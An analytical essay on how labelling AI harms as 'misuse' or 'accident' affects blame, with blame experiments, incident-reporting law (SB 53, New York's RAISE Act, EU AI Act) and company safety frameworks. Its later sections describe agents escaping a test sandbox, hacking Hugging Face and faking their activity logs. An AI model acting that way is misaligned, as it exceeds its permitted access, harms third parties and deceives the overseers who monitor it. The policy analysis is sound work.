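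The driver-focused text reduced blame of the victim by 30 per cent, according to BikePGH's *From Victim-Blaming to Solutions* (2023), a tip sheet for journalists adapted from the paper. Linking the crash to other crashes helped readers see further causes and increased support for sidewalks, crosswalks and lower speeds. We can't tell from the percentage how much readers blamed the victim to begin with, and the reduction would matter less if they blamed the victim only a little.

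Hannigan (2021), in *News coverage affects perceived blame in traffic crashes*, points out that people say "a car hit a person" but would never say that a hammer did. The car sentence leaves out the driver, just as "The chatbot gave him the recipe" leaves out whoever decided what the chatbot would answer. In the Uber crash, which was both a road crash and an AI harm, the NTSB listed Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk among the contributing factors. The op-ed *Hey Reporters, Stop Blaming Crashes on the Victims* (2019) advises reporters who mention such a detail to check whether there was a crosswalk nearby.

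But the comparison has limits. The driver-focused story took blame off a victim, whereas critics of the word "misuse" complain that it shifts blame from a company to a wrongdoer, who usually deserves much of it. The crash stories also differed in whole sentences and in the background they gave, a bigger change than swapping one noun for another. Most readers have used roads all their lives, but few know who sets a chatbot's filter, so they may depend more on the wording of an AI story, or they may never think of the company unless the story mentions it.

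### The user's intent and the system's autonomy

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five experiments with British and American participants. In nearly all the stories used in the experiments, an AI system hacks hundreds of bank accounts after talking to a user called Henry Brown. Participants rated each party's blame on a separate scale from 0 to 100, so they could blame every party fully. They also rated how far each party had caused the harm and could have foreseen it.

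In one version Brown tells the system to break into the accounts, which is misuse. In another he only asks it to "generate money quickly", and the system chooses to hack the bank. This is an accident in the broad sense, since Brown didn't ask for a crime and the developer didn't want one. In a third version, the system chooses the goal as well. The second and fourth experiments produced these average ratings:

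| What happened | User | AI system | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| User orders the hacking | 87 | 47 | Not in the story |
| User asks for money; AI chooses to hack | 50 | 74 | Not in the story |
| AI chooses both the goal and the hacking | 49 | 73 | Not in the story |
| User orders the hacking; developer had found the danger in tests and released the system anyway | 88 | 49 | 78 |
| User asks for money; AI chooses to hack; developer had not tested it properly | 36 | 68 | 82 |

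Intent strongly affected how much people blamed the user. In the two stories with a developer, the user's blame was 51 points higher when he ordered the crime, a gap of 1.8 standard deviations (anything above 0.8 is usually called large). The AI system's blame was 0.6 standard deviations lower when he ordered it. The developer's blame differed by only about 4 points, which was not statistically significant.

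This counts against the strongest version of the critics' argument. The participants had a criminal to blame, and they still gave the developer 78 out of 100. They also thought the developer was better placed than the criminal to foresee the harm. They rated the criminal about the same whether or not the story included a developer, so the developer's conduct did not make them more lenient towards the criminal. That fits the defenders' point that people can blame the user without blaming the company less.

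But this evidence is weaker than it looks. The developer ignored a known danger in the story with Brown's crime and failed to test in the other. If people think ignoring a known danger is worse, Brown's crime might have drawn some blame away from the company without the averages showing it. With about 80 people in each group, the results are also consistent with a true gap of up to 13 points. More importantly, participants read about the developer's failings and then had to rate them, while critics of "misuse" worry about readers who never hear of those failings or don't think to ask about them.

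The experiment also can't separate the label's effect from that of the facts. The story in which Brown orders the crime calls him "a malicious user", while the others call him "a user". The word "malicious" may have contributed to his score of 88, but his instruction probably accounts for most of it.

The fifth experiment comes closer to a test of wording. Carro and Lagnado retold the story in which the system chooses to hack, but described the system as two components, a language model that plans and a tool that acts. Brown did the same thing as before, yet his blame fell from 50 to 28. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people spread responsibility over however many parties they see. The earlier story also said that Brown wanted the money for a political campaign, so the description of the system wasn't the only difference. But his blame was 45 in the first experiment, which had a single AI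 system and didn't mention the campaign, so the campaign is unlikely to explain the whole drop. If a technical description of a machine can change how much people blame a person by this much, the words "misuse" and "accident" probably sometimes affect blame too.

Participants also judged people more harshly than machines. When Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so that the AI system asked for money and Brown decided to hack the bank, participants gave him 94 for the decision, compared with 74 when the system had made it.

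### Where the machine's share goes

An AI system can't pay compensation, so when a court divides up the fault, someone else has to take over any share assigned to the AI. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, 2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases of unintended harm. Each participant read two of four stories, which included one about a leaked manuscript and one about an AI system that deleted a business's data. Participants divided 100 per cent of the fault among the victim, the user, the AI system and its deployer. After learning that an AI system can't legally be at fault, they divided the fault again among the other three.

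About 36 per cent of the jurors assigned some of the fault to the AI system in at least one story. One of them put 65 per cent on the system that deleted the data and nothing separately on the company, because the company "wasn't directly involved in the deletion". Critics complain about this focus on the last cause, and the juror arrived at it without anyone using the word "accident". Another juror also blamed the system, but reasoned that it could delete files only if the deployer's settings allowed it to.

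One juror first assigned 10 per cent of the blame to the victim, 40 to the deployer, 35 to the user and 15 to the AI system. When the AI system's share is reassigned, the deployer's should rise to 55 per cent if it answers for its system as an employer does for an employee, or to about 47 if everyone's share should grow in proportion. The juror instead cut the deployer's share to 30 per cent and raised the victim's to 25 and the user's to 45.

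By the employer standard, some of the AI system's share moved to the victim or the user in 71 of the 97 judgements that had blamed it. By the proportional standard, this happened in 26 of 95. The lower figure is safer to rely on because the higher one includes jurors who merely scaled up everyone's share. Some of the 26 may also be noise, since people rarely give identical percentages twice and no comparison group divided the fault a second time with the AI system still on the list.

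Companies can therefore benefit when people blame the machine, at least with a minority of jurors. Killoran and Park (2026), in *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, also worry that treating an algorithm as the culprit can shield the engineers and executives who shaped it. But they don't want officials to dismiss such blame as irrational, because they think it contains information about what failed. People who say they have no idea how a system works point to a lack of transparency, and people who say it overruled them point to a lack of human control. When people say a system should never have been allowed to do something, it has probably crossed a moral line. This is an opinion article without new data, but it suggests a sensible use for complaints that blame the wrong culprit.

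Nguyen and colleagues also taught some jurors legal rules under which a small change in the percentages could decide how much the victim would receive. Few jurors changed their percentages enough to affect the award. People's views of fault may therefore be fairly stable once they have thought a case through, so labels may matter more to someone skimming the news than to a jury.

### What experts say about responsibility

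Experts on AI risk put the main responsibility on developers and governments. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their answers. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds. They came from 37 countries and rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people judged each one.

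For nearly all of the 24 risks, the typical expert rated developers of general-purpose AI as "highly" or "primarily" responsible, the top two points on a five-point scale. Governments, regulators and standards bodies received about the same ratings. Agreement about developers was particularly common for the safety of AI systems and for malicious use, so these experts mostly hold the company that built the tool responsible even when a criminal uses it to do harm.

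Experts rated users and the affected public as highly or extremely vulnerable to nearly every risk, but at most moderately responsible. One wrote that holding affected people responsible "risks reinforcing harm by misplacing accountability". Developers are best placed to prevent these harms but would suffer less from them. They were rated moderately to highly vulnerable, mostly to lawsuits, regulation and damage to their reputations.

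These ratings show who the experts thought should act, not whom they blamed. The survey defined responsibility as a mixture of obligation, capability and causal influence, so a developer could score highly just for being able to fix the problem. The panel was also partly self-selected, and 79 per cent of its members came from Europe or North America. The experts rated different risks rather than the same risk under different names, so their answers can't show what effect a label has. They do show that people can think about malicious use without concluding that it is mainly the user's job to prevent it.

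### The missing experiment

None of these studies compares people told that an AI harm was misuse with people told that the same harm was an accident. A limited search found no other study that does, though one may exist. The experiment would be cheap and fairly simple to run.

The experiment needs a harm that could fairly be called either misuse or an accident. The invented case of the loosened filter would work, because the man wanted to frighten his neighbour but nobody wanted her in hospital. Every participant would read a short news story about it, with the event described in the headline and in one official's comment as "misuse", "an accident" or, as a neutral comparison, "an incident". Half of each group would also read that the company had loosened the filter against its safety staff's advice, making six versions of the story.

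Participants should rate the man, the company and the chatbot on separate scales, as Carro and Lagnado's did. If they had to divide 100 points, more blame for the man would mean less for the others. They should also give separate ratings for causing the harm, deserving blame, owing compensation and having to prevent similar harm, since a label might affect only some of these. Then they could choose among remedies such as prosecuting the man, tightening the filter and setting a minimum standard for the industry.

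The critics mainly worry that the word "misuse" draws attention away from the company. Ratings alone wouldn't detect this, because asking people about the company reminds them of it. Before giving any ratings, each participant should therefore choose one more document to open: the man's chat history, the company's testing records or a report on its competitors. If the critics are right, people who read "misuse" will choose the testing records less often.

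Each group would need about 490 people, or nearly 3,000 in all, for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 5-point change in the company's blame at the usual 5 per cent significance level. This assumes that 5 points is the smallest change worth caring about and that ratings have a standard deviation of 28, near the top of the range in Carro and Lagnado's ratings of the developer. The calculation for each group is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 28² ÷ 5² ≈ 490.

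The critics' case against "misuse" would be weak if the company's blame stayed within 5 points of the neutral version and people opened its records just as often. Defenders say that one can use the word and still examine the company's decision. That would be hard to maintain if "misuse" clearly lowered the company's blame even among people who had read about the warning. If the word raised the man's blame without changing the company's, that would count against Maitra and colleagues' view that there is limited room for blaming both.

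The groups that read about the warning are again the important ones for "accident". If these groups blamed the company as much for an "accident" as for an "incident", Krueger's complaint would look weak. If they blamed it much less for an "accident", Byrnes and Shah would have to accept that the word excuses more than they thought.

The labels might also matter only when the story leaves out the warning. Readers would then be using the label to guess at what they weren't told, and journalists would do more good by reporting the company's decision than by arguing about what to call the result. The road study makes this fairly plausible, because its readers supported safer roads more when the story gave them the background.

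Reading a single news story can't reproduce the effect of hearing company statements about misuse for years, so a null result would not rule out that the word affects whom people blame. The experiment would be worth repeating with journalists and legislative staff, because the documents they choose to open affect what everyone else reads.

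## Which harms must be reported

The difference between misuse and accident matters in law if a company's duty to report a harm depends on how the harm came about. The main reporting rules for powerful AI models are California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, the EU's AI Act and a code of practice that accompanies the EU Act. The two American laws define most reportable events by both cause and size, while the European rules mainly list outcomes.

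### California's definitions

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to any company that has trained or started to train a frontier model, with the threshold set at 10^26 computing operations. The company must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company must alert the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

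That definition relies on another one, "catastrophic risk". The archive AGORA keeps an unofficial copy of the law, AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). In it, a catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that the company's work on a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of these things:

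- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or does something else unsupervised that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

When an AI helps someone with weapons, that is usually misuse, although the wording doesn't mention intent. When an AI evades control, that is plainly loss of control. A crime that an AI commits unsupervised is usually loss of control too, but the wording also fits a criminal who starts an AI agent and leaves it to work alone.

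Read literally, the list has a gap. A hacker who closely guides an AI system through an attack is supervising the system, so the attack fits none of the three descriptions, even if it does $2 billion of damage. Yet the legislature's findings mention AI-enabled hacking as a danger. A court might close the gap by deciding that a criminal's supervision isn't "meaningful".

The law also leaves out risks from information that people could get in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model, the law's term for a general-purpose model. A company could therefore argue that its chatbot only repeated a textbook, but not that a rival's chatbot would have given the same answer.

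A critical safety incident is any of four events:

| Clause | What happens | Cause | Harm needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen weights | Someone gets unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or takes them | Usually misuse | A death or bodily injury |
| Catastrophic harm | A catastrophic risk comes true | Weapons misuse, unsupervised crime or loss of control | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage |
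| Loss of control | The developer loses control of a frontier model | Loss of control | A death or bodily injury |
| Deception | A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Early loss of control | None |

The deception clause exempts tests designed to bring out that behaviour. The figures in the catastrophic-harm row follow Arnold and Llerena's reading in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026), a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI.

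No clause requires a report based on the outcome alone, and the amount of harm required depends on the cause. One injury is enough if the developer loses control of the model, but if the model helps a user with a weapon, the developer must report it only if the user kills or seriously injures more than 50 people.

In the invented case of the loosened filter, the neighbour suffered a bodily injury, but nobody stole the model's weights and the company never lost control of its chatbot. The chatbot answered a question, much as the managers had accepted it would. On this reading, SB 53 would not require a report. If the company had lost control of the chatbot and it had injured her in the same way, the company would have had to report it.

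The legislature added part of the harm requirement late. In September 2025 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) listed the changes legislators had made to meet opponents' concerns. They had limited some categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm" and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The analysis also sorted AI risks into malicious use, malfunction and systemic risk, but the reporting clauses cover none of its examples of systemic risk, such as lost jobs and a market dominated by a few firms. The thresholds look more like a political compromise than a result of the vocabulary, though the vocabulary may have influenced which causes anyone thought to list.

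### New York before and after the amendment

New York amended its RAISE Act in March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to IRMI, an insurance research publisher. The final text, published by the New York State Senate, defines "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incident" in the same words as California's law but sets a shorter reporting deadline. A developer must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it has happened, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that it has.

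The findings in California's law refer to catastrophic risks "from both malicious uses and malfunctions". New York's law has nearly the same sentence in its findings but stops at "catastrophic risks". Since the two laws' definitions are identical, naming the two categories in California's findings made no difference to what companies have to report.

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 was quite different (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2025, *RTFB the RAISE Act*). It defined "critical harm" as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, that a large developer's model had caused or "materially enabled". The harm had to involve either a weapon of mass destruction or a model that, without meaningful human intervention, did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it.

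That version also had a special rule for harm by an "intervening human actor", which in most cases means misuse. Such harm would not count as the result of the developer's activities unless all of these conditions held:

- the activities were a substantial factor in the harm;
- the person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence of them;
- the developer could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm through a different design, better security or safety protocols.

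This rule partly supports the critics of the word "misuse", because it was harder to connect the harm to the company when a wrongdoer was involved. But the rule also required someone to examine the company's design. Managers who had ignored a warning about a filter would have had trouble showing that the result was unforeseeable or that they could not have prevented it.

The rule would have suited a lawsuit better than a reporting duty. If someone had used a chatbot to help carry out a mass killing, the developer would have had to decide whether it could have foreseen and prevented the crime to know whether the law counted the killing as a critical harm. Filing a report would then have come close to admitting that it could have prevented the crime, so the developer would have had a strong reason not to file.

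The amended law drops the rule, so a developer no longer has to decide whether it could have prevented a particular person's conduct. The law still requires a "foreseeable" risk to which the developer materially contributes. A clause on enforcement preserves large developers' right to argue that "another person, entity, or factor" may be responsible for a harm, but it does not excuse a failure to report or guarantee that the argument will succeed. The amendment moves the question of the user's responsibility from the definition to any later dispute, which is a better place for it.

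The final law is narrower in another respect. The 2025 version also required reports of lesser events, even if no one was injured, when they gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. These included a model acting on its own rather than at a user's request, a critical failure of technical controls, and unauthorised use of a model. The final text requires a report before anyone is hurt only in cases of deception.

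### The European rules

The AI Act defines a "serious incident" in Article 3(49). It is an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four outcomes:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of obligations under EU law that are meant to protect fundamental rights;
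- serious harm to property or the environment.

These clauses name outcomes and do not mention intent. "Malfunctioning" describes a cause, but the Act also covers an "incident", which it does not define. The natural reading is that a criminal's use of a system can be an incident, so misuse must be reported if the harm is serious enough.

Article 73 requires reports only from providers of high-risk systems. These systems include AI for hiring, credit decisions and policing, and safety components of some regulated products. The provider, roughly the developer, must report an incident once it establishes a causal link to the system, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The deadline is 15 days after it learns of the incident, or 10 days for a death and 2 for disruption of critical infrastructure.

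The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems in the listed areas of use and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 73 binds only providers of high-risk systems, so in practice its reporting duty seems to be delayed until those dates too.

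Under Article 55, which has applied since August 2025, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

The code of practice for general-purpose models gives the details for companies that choose to sign it, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A signatory must send a first report when its model has directly or indirectly led to one of the following outcomes, or when it suspects this with reasonable likelihood.

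| Outcome | Deadline after the company learns of its model's involvement |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to physical or mental health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

What a report must contain matters as much as what triggers it. California and New York require the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain statement, and whether the event involved internal use of the model. A company could comply in a few sentences and mention only what a malicious user did. The European code calls for the chain of events and a root cause analysis, including any safeguards that failed or that someone bypassed, so a full report on the loosened filter would have to explain that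 the managers had loosened it.

### Five cases

The table applies each set of rules to five cases. It assumes the company trained the model itself and is large enough for the rules to cover it. Except for the state's position on the Hugging Face break-in, the answers are interpretations of the rules, not rulings. California and New York share a column because their definitions match, although New York's law was not yet in force when the break-in happened.

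| Case | California and New York | AI Act, Article 73 | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot gives a user expert help with a chemical weapon, and he kills ten people | No. Size: too few victims | No. Type of system: a general chatbot is not usually high-risk | Yes, within 10 days |
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | Disputed, but California's emergency office said no. Size: nobody was hurt | Probably not. Type of system | Probably, within 5 days |
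| A user dies by suicide after long conversations with a chatbot | No. Cause: no loss of control or stolen weights | Usually not. Type of system | Yes, within 10 days, if the company suspects a link |
| A hiring system works as designed and unlawfully disadvantages older applicants | No. Cause, and discrimination is not a listed harm | Probably, once the duty applies | Possibly, within 15 days |
| A companion app leaves millions of users slightly lonelier | No. Cause, and there is no single incident | No. Size: no one person suffers serious harm | No. Size |

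Some of the European answers are less certain than they look. The code's commitment covers a model's whole life, and the Act's preamble mentions serious incidents caused by the "development or use" of a model. That wording seems to include a break-in during testing, but a company might reply that the rules don't apply to a model it has never released. The hiring company might argue that a system doing exactly what its designers intended is not an "incident".

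Harms that go unreported because they are too small give little support to the critics of the labels, since a lower threshold would solve the problem without any change of vocabulary. For example, California's law would have required a report of the break-in if it had injured a single person, assuming it counts as a loss of control. The ten deaths from the chemical weapon are a mixed case, because they are too few to require a report, but the law sets a much higher threshold for this cause than for loss of control.

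The suicide, the biased hiring system and the companion app give the critics more support. The American definitions exclude all three harms because of how they came about, and would still exclude them if they were larger. But none of these cases is misuse in the usual sense, and none involves a system that escaped anyone's control. In each, an ordinary product did roughly what somebody built it to do. The definitions cover weapons, theft and runaway systems, and are weakest on harm from a product's ordinary design.

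Defenders of SB 53 could fairly answer that it covers catastrophes and that other laws deal with discrimination and consumer products. From July 2027, California's separate law on companion chatbots, SB 243, will require operators to report each year how often they have referred users to crisis services. The state can learn something about demand for help from these counts, but they don't include deaths.

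### What officials said about the break-in

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face about six months after SB 53 took effect. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, said that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, also quotes a spokesperson for the office as saying that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". In these remarks, neither of them says which part of the definition the break-in failed to meet.

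In July, Arnold and Llerena worked through the clauses, ruled out the three that require serious harm, and concentrated on deception. They thought the agents might have deceived OpenAI, but nothing public at the time showed whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The exception for tests probably did not apply, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking on set tasks and hadn't planned for an attack on a real company. They considered increased catastrophic risk the hardest condition to meet, since the attack had injured nobody and cost little. They concluded that it was unclear whether OpenAI had to report the attack, and that arguably it did not.

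KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says the law "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The law's text doesn't support such a broad reading. The exception appears only in the deception clause and covers only tests designed to bring out deceptive behaviour.

METR's investigation, published on 26 August after both the legal analysis and the hearing, strengthens the argument for reporting. According to Mission Local, it found that the agents faked parts of their own activity logs. That looks very much like deceiving a developer to subvert its monitoring. Whether the incident meets the condition about catastrophic risk remains open. The law's definition of that risk includes unsupervised cyberattacks, but someone would still have to show that this one made mass casualties or a billion dollars of damage materially more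 likely.

No filing about the break-in appears to have become public, but OpenAI may still have made one. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law, and Cal OES invites companies on its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page to submit them confidentially. The office's first summary of incidents, which will not name companies, is due in 2027. According to KQED, OpenAI told Bloomberg that it had been in contact with law enforcement and other government authorities, but that contact may not have included a report under SB 53.

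Mission Local reports that SB 53 did not cover the break-ins by Anthropic's and Meta's models either. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying" with the law. California's attorney general has announced an investigation into the OpenAI hack, although the state's emergency office thought the company did not have to report it.

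The state might also learn of such events from summaries that large developers must send to the emergency office, normally every three months. These summaries cover any assessments the developers make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. Arnold and Llerena see a weakness in arrangements like this, because a company can report less by assessing less if its duty to report depends on a risk assessment that has no minimum standard.

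### Reporting by outcome

One alternative is to drop causes from the definition and require a report whenever an AI system contributes to a listed harm, as the European rules nearly do. The ten deaths, the suicide and the neighbour's hospital stay would then have to be reported, and nobody would first need to decide whether they were misuse or accidents. The OECD's incident monitor works similarly. Its machine-written entry, *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), classifies the break-in as an incident because it led to a cyberattack that compromised another company's infrastructure.

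It is hard to decide when a system has contributed to a harm. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million regular users, who die by suicide at about the worldwide rate of 9 per 100,000 a year. Around 9,000 users would then die by suicide each year even if the chatbot had no effect on any of them. If a rule counted every such death, it would be hard to pick out the cases in which the chatbot did harm. Requiring proof of causation would produce few reports, since a company would have to prove its own chatbot contributed to a death, something the user's family might spend years trying to prove in court.

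The European standard of "reasonable likelihood" is a compromise between these extremes, but it lets the company judge its own product first. A company that never looks through a dead user's conversations may never suspect a link between its product and the death. Anyone applying the standard to chatbots would have to decide when a company must look, for instance after the family complains or a coroner makes a request.

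Under an order first issued in 2021, the US road safety regulator requires manufacturers to report certain serious crashes if the automated driving system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact, whatever caused the crash. Manufacturers must therefore report such a crash even if the car handed control back to the driver just before impact. A comparable rule for chatbots might cover a user's death soon after a conversation in which they discussed suicide. It would be much less precise, because a conversation can influence someone for weeks and the company often won't learn of the death.

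Outcome triggers also require a report only after the damage is done, and better evidence of causation would not fix that. On 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, OpenAI's responders knew that agents were getting around the network's limits in a cybersecurity test. A rule that required a death, an injury or a completed breach would not have made OpenAI report this that day. Such a rule would also not require a report if a chatbot helped someone design a weapon and the police arrested him before he could use it.

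For this reason Arnold and Llerena want reporting to depend on how much the government or the public would learn about risk from an event. They would include unexpected events, signs of advanced biological or cyber capabilities, and failures of safety or security, even if no one has been hurt. They object to requiring proof of deception or increased risk beforehand, because the report is supposed to supply the information needed to judge both. New York's 2025 version had a similar aim, and its clauses on autonomous behaviour and failed controls would have fitted the events of late June and July much better than the final text does.

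Others have since moved in this direction. In August OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53's vetoed predecessor, called for SB 53 to require monitoring of models in training or testing for conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information (Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). Because of the word "could", the requirement would cover events before any breach. However, the quoted proposal doesn't mention reporting such conduct to the state. In Congress, the FRONTIER bill sets a 72-hour deadline for reports and lists four triggers for them, three of which don't require harm, according to the LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace*.

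Wider triggers would mean more reports, many of them about nothing serious. This need not burden companies much while the required report is so short. Mowshowitz showed that two sentences would have satisfied the 2025 New York version, and he saw no reason why writing them within three days should distract anyone from dealing with the incident. Arnold and Llerena suggest that companies send a brief notice first and the details after the emergency, with periodic summaries for less urgent events. They would also let companies combine and anonymise some reports, so that a company doesn't suffer for finding its own problems.

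Officials still have to read the reports and decide which ones matter. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment study of how to carry out SB 53, count this sorting among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years. They also think the state will need to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. If companies had to report a broad range of incidents but the form asked for only two sentences, and no staff followed up, officials would have a long list of events and little idea of what the companies had decided beforehand.

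New York can change its reporting requirements more easily than California can. Its law sets up an office in the Department of Financial Services that can add requirements by rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. California's legislators removed the attorney general's power to change which developers the law covers by regulation, and SB 53 gives the emergency office no general power to widen the definition of an incident. On 18 September Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations, according to Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*. His order cannot change the statute, so a broader duty to report would probably need a new vote in the legislature.

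## Which safeguards the law and company rules require

Unlike a duty to report, safeguards have to be in place before something goes wrong, and AI companies have written most of the detailed rules for them. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, but mostly lets them choose the safeguards. A company's own list of dangers therefore has legal weight, so it matters which harms the list omits.

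### OpenAI's thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets thresholds for dangerous abilities. The company tests each new frontier model for these abilities, and a model that reaches the "High" threshold in any of them must have certain safeguards before release. Anthropic describes its own commitments as "if-then" because a stricter set of safeguards applies if a model can do a particular dangerous thing.

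| Ability | What counts as High | Safeguards against misuse | Safeguards against misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives a novice real help in making a known threat | Before release outside the company | Not required |
| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the search for flaws worth exploiting | For release outside the company | For large-scale use inside the company |
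| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every researcher a capable engineer as an assistant | Not required | Not required |

All three abilities also require security controls, which protect the model itself from theft.

The weapons row deals only with misuse. The cybersecurity row covers both dangers, because a model that is good at hacking could help a criminal or get around the company's own monitoring. AI self-improvement fits neither label well. The worry is that research could speed up until the company can no longer check what it is building, which could happen without anyone misusing the model or the model disobeying anyone.

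The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* says that cybersecurity is the only category that triggers safeguards against misalignment, which is true of the main rules. But in a separate list of abilities it is still researching, OpenAI mentions a possible further step, a report on misalignment safeguards for any model that reaches High in any category, including one that is dangerous only in biology.

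Whether the risk is misuse or misalignment determines what OpenAI has to prove. To show that malicious users can't cause severe harm, the company can argue that the model reliably refuses them, that monitors will catch those it helps, or that only trusted people have access. To show that a misaligned model can't cause such harm, the company can argue that the model is unable to act alone, that it follows human values or instructions, that overseers would stop it, or that it lacks the necessary permissions.

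But a company that identifies the right danger can still put its safeguards in the wrong place. The framework required misalignment safeguards for "large-scale internal deployment", but the agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking part in a test. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that the company had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and frontier training runs, which it thought carried the most risk.

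OpenAI now requires monitoring for all such training and tests of its more capable models. If an alert suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to confirm that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the model Astra had reached "Critical", the level above High, in cybersecurity, and discussed abuse by users and the model's alignment under separate headings. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, instead arranges the safeguards by stage. Researchers contain models in sandboxes, staff test a model's alignment and monitor it closely during internal use, and the company guards against both misuse and misalignment after release. This arrangement is better suited to the failure in July.

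### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

The other two companies guard against broadly similar dangers. The table gives the main categories and is not exhaustive.

| Company | Misuse | The system's own behaviour | Neither label fits well |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; manipulation | Cyberattacks; loss of control | Automated AI research |
| Anthropic | Biological and chemical weapons | Misalignment in high-stakes settings | Automated AI research |
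| Google DeepMind | Cyberattacks; manipulation; weapons, including biological and chemical ones | Misalignment | Automated AI research |

Anthropic's policy dates from 2023, when people used language models mostly through chat windows, and the company has since had to deal with models that act on their own. It has promised a report on the risk of sabotage for every future model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that misaligned models are more likely to cause a catastrophe when used inside the company than when used by customers. It also has a section on "deliberately engineered misalignment", which presumably means that a person makes the model untrustworthy on purpose and would be both misuse and misalignment.

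Companies protect less consistently against their own people. In May 2025 Anthropic excluded "sophisticated insiders" from the scope of one of its security standards. OpenAI says its safeguards at the Critical level will have to withstand malicious actors inside and outside the company. Neither commitment deals directly with a chief executive who has permission to use the model and wants to use it to seize power.

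### How manipulation left the list and came back

In April 2025, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as one of its models' dangerous abilities (Fortune, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, 2025). It said that persuasion did not meet its definition of severe harm and that many of the problems needed "solutions at a systemic or societal level". The company said it would rely on other measures, including investigating influence operations and restricting the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying.

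Thirteen months later, OpenAI addressed manipulation again in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal obligations in California and under the EU's code of practice. The code requires signatories to assess harmful manipulation, among other risks. OpenAI (2026) still calls the older framework the foundation of its approach.

The new document has three tiers of ability for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but none for manipulation. OpenAI describes its approach to manipulation as exploratory and thinks monitoring after release will often work better than tests before it. This view has some merit, because an influence campaign may consist of thousands of posts that each look harmless, and a test of the model wouldn't reveal who was sending them. But although the law got manipulation back onto the list, OpenAI hasn't committed to stronger safeguards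 at any level of persuasive ability.

### Harms that trigger nothing

To qualify for OpenAI's closest tracking, a risk has to meet five criteria:

- There is a plausible way for the ability to cause the harm.
- The company can measure the ability.
- The harm is severe, meaning that thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or that the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars.
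- The harm is new, in that nobody could have caused it in the same way, on the same scale or at the same cost with the tools of about 2021.
- People feel the harm at once, or there is no feasible way to repair it.

These criteria exclude most of the harms that have put AI companies in the news. Making fake nude pictures is clearly misuse, but it doesn't kill thousands of people, and software for it existed before 2021. The harm from a biased hiring system is also not severe enough. The company's second framework sets a much lower threshold, which includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident, but these cases still fall far below it.

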